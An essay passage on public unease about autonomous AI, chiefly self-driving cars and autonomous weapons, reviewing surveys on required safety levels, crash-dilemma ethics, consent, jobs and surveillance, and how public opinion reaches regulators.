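Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar preference in medicine in a March poll. It asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Eighty-one percent wanted both a human and AI, 14 percent a human alone and 3 percent AI alone. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac thought the result reflected a lack of trust in AI. But wanting both is sensible unless adding the doctor makes the readings less accurate, and few patients could know whether that happens.

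### How safe people want the car to be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants, on how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people would ride in it. Participants demanded far more safety from the software than from human drivers. One reason was algorithm aversion. Another was that they thought they drove better than average, so a car that was merely safer than the average driver seemed less safe than driving themselves. The researchers found both biases hard to overcome.

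Many drivers do overrate themselves. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88 percent of the American students placed themselves in the safer half of their group. But it is possible for most drivers to be safer than the *average*. Suppose 100 drivers have 10 crashes a year, and the 20 most reckless have six of them. The other 80 share four crashes, so each has half the average risk. A car 30 percent safer than average would be more dangerous than any of those 80 drivers.

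People who demand a very safe car may therefore be right about their own interests, even if a lower standard would save more lives overall. This reasoning applies less to taxis, because the passenger would otherwise be trusting a stranger's driving.

### Whom the car should save

Some of the public debate has been about whom a car should kill when it can't save everyone. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed about 1,900 Americans in six online studies. In one, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people wanted to ride in cars that would protect them, and they disliked the idea of the government requiring the sacrifice. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it.

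This is a social dilemma because each person wants other people's cars to protect the greatest number, but wants an exception for their own. Forcing everyone to follow the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose it saved ten lives a year in these rare emergencies but delayed the switch to self-driving cars for 10 percent of driving. If 40,000 people a year would die with human drivers and self-driving cars halved that risk, the delay would cause 2,000 more deaths a year.

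The Moral Machine website let visitors choose whom a car with failed brakes should hit. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The visitors were volunteers and disproportionately young men, so the results don't represent any country's population. Popular preferences also don't have to become rules. A German government ethics commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by age or sex.

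Engineers say these dilemmas seldom affect real designs. Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that his team had never encountered one and that the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes". A car that detects a danger early enough to choose a victim can usually stop or slow down, and swerving may create a new danger. In the cases described earlier, such as the Uber test car's collision with Elaine Herzberg, the software failed to identify correctly what was in front of the car.

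Bonnefon and his colleagues reply that ordinary driving also distributes risk. A car that passes between a lorry and a cyclist can leave a little more room for one or the other. Over millions of trips, that choice will affect how many passengers and how many cyclists are hurt. How much room to leave is a better question for the public to debate than whom to hit when the brakes fail, and companies could answer it with data.

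### What crash rates don't measure

Part of the unease has little to do with crashes. *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (hi-tech.ua, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans in which 53 percent were unwilling to use a robotaxi, and many would still be reluctant if the cars were completely safe. Some may not have believed a car could be completely safe, but others may have had different objections.

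One reason for the unease is lack of consent. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, but a cyclist beside it hasn't agreed to the risk. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from ones that others impose on them. Later researchers disputed his figure, but the distinction between chosen and imposed risks is reasonable. Cyclists don't consent to the risk from human drivers either, though they can vote on the rules for both human drivers and driverless cars.

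People also worry about losing control and having no one to blame. A careful driver can lower his own risk, but a passenger in a self-driving car can do almost nothing. If the car hits his child, there may be no individual to blame, only a company with good lawyers. Lower crash rates make such cases rarer but no easier for the family. Rules such as Britain's, which hold a particular company responsible, address the problem more directly.

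Job losses are a more practical fear. According to KPBS (2026), about 85 percent of 4,631 Americans expected driverless cars to cost jobs, and 46 percent expected them to widen the income gap, while 6 percent expected them to narrow it. The researchers, at the University of California San Diego, used answers from late 2021 (HealthDay, *Most Americans Say They Don’t Trust Driverless Cars*, 2026), before most people could have ridden in a driverless car. But a taxi driver who judges the crash risk correctly may still oppose driverless cars because they threaten his job.

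People also fear concentrated power. A few companies could control much of a city's traffic, and their cars film the streets as they drive. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 76 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance (Rocco, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*). The danger is greater with weapons. Some soldiers may refuse a government's order to fire on its own citizens. Drones that act alone would remove that check, and the more reliable they were, the greater the danger would be.

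In *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, Change Research asked voters what should happen if an AI company objects to a military use of its technology. Forty-two percent said the company should decide, 17 percent said the military should be able to use the technology, and 23 percent wanted a compromise.

### Whether a ride changes people's minds

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of past riders said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 percent of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). The TBD National Center reports that in a University of Texas survey of 8,567 people, past riders were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone in one, or walking or driving near one.

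These gaps don't prove that riding changes opinion, because people who already liked the idea are more likely to have tried it. Only 5 percent of Americans have ridden in one. If riding had changed nobody's mind, Pew's figures would mean that about 30 percent of comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with 3 percent of the rest, which is quite believable.

Surveying the same people before and after a ride is a better test. Xu and colleagues did this with 300 students in China in *What Drives People to Accept Automated Vehicles?* (2018), and found that the students' trust rose. The sample may not be typical, and the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted. A stronger test would offer free rides to a random half of a city's residents and survey both halves a year later.

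Even if rides increase trust, they don't necessarily make people's judgement more accurate. Someone who takes 20 uneventful trips of five miles has seen 100 miles of driving, from which they can learn almost nothing about how often the car injures people.

### How unease reaches designers

Public unease affects designers mostly through politics. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, whatever the truck's safety record. The Teamsters union supported it to protect both safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

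Cities often have less power over driverless cars than their residents expect. In August 2023, a state commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo offer paid rides at all hours in San Francisco, although city officials objected that the cars had obstructed fire engines. Protesters disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and in February 2024 a crowd set fire to a Waymo. In Boston, where Waymo hoped to operate, councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in each car.

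Companies can also lose customers. In an August 2025 poll, about 70 percent of Americans said they would not ride in a robotaxi, and about a third said Tesla's self-driving software made them less likely to buy a Tesla (Molla, 2025, *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving*). This is a bigger problem for carmakers than for taxi companies. In a city of a million adults, the 7 percent who told Pew they would be very or extremely comfortable would amount to 70,000 potential passengers, enough to keep many taxis busy. The other 930,000 couldn't put the company out of business by staying away, but their votes could affect how it is regulated.

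Unease about weapons has reached companies mainly through their employees. In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a letter protesting the company's contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, including Palantir. Polls have also shown opposition to autonomous weapons for years, but there is still no treaty, perhaps because few people vote on the issue.

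### Whether unease should set the level of autonomy

The best argument for letting public unease limit autonomy is that the people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Companies know more about their cars than cyclists do, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger a cyclist should accept for someone else's convenience. Public suspicion can also be useful when the evidence is thin. People who were nervous when Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025 hadn't seen the company's data, but they turned out to be right, because its cars drove into construction zones the following spring.

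A company that moves no faster than the public will tolerate is also less likely to provoke the backlash that Kalra feared.

On the other hand, if a city keeps out safer self-driving cars because voters overrate their own driving, the victims will include children too young to vote. Public opinion is also an unreliable limit on weapons because it is easy to sway. A government that wanted to drop human approval could tell voters that a rival had already done so, and Gallup's results suggest that many would then agree to drop it.

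Unease can also lead to the wrong remedy. Most people want a human to make the final decision, and an army could satisfy them with an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds. An attendant in every taxi would reassure passengers even if he were no more alert than Uber's safety driver.

Public opinion should carry more weight on some questions than on others. Voters are entitled to decide whether cyclists should bear more risk so that passengers bear less, whether displaced drivers deserve compensation, and who may see the video that cars record. They are poorly placed to judge whether a car recognises a closed lane or a drone can tell a tractor from a tank, because that takes tests and published records. Regulators should also be wary of relaxing as the public grows more comfortable, since riders may stop worrying after a few dozen trips, while measuring a fleet's death rate takes billions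 of miles.
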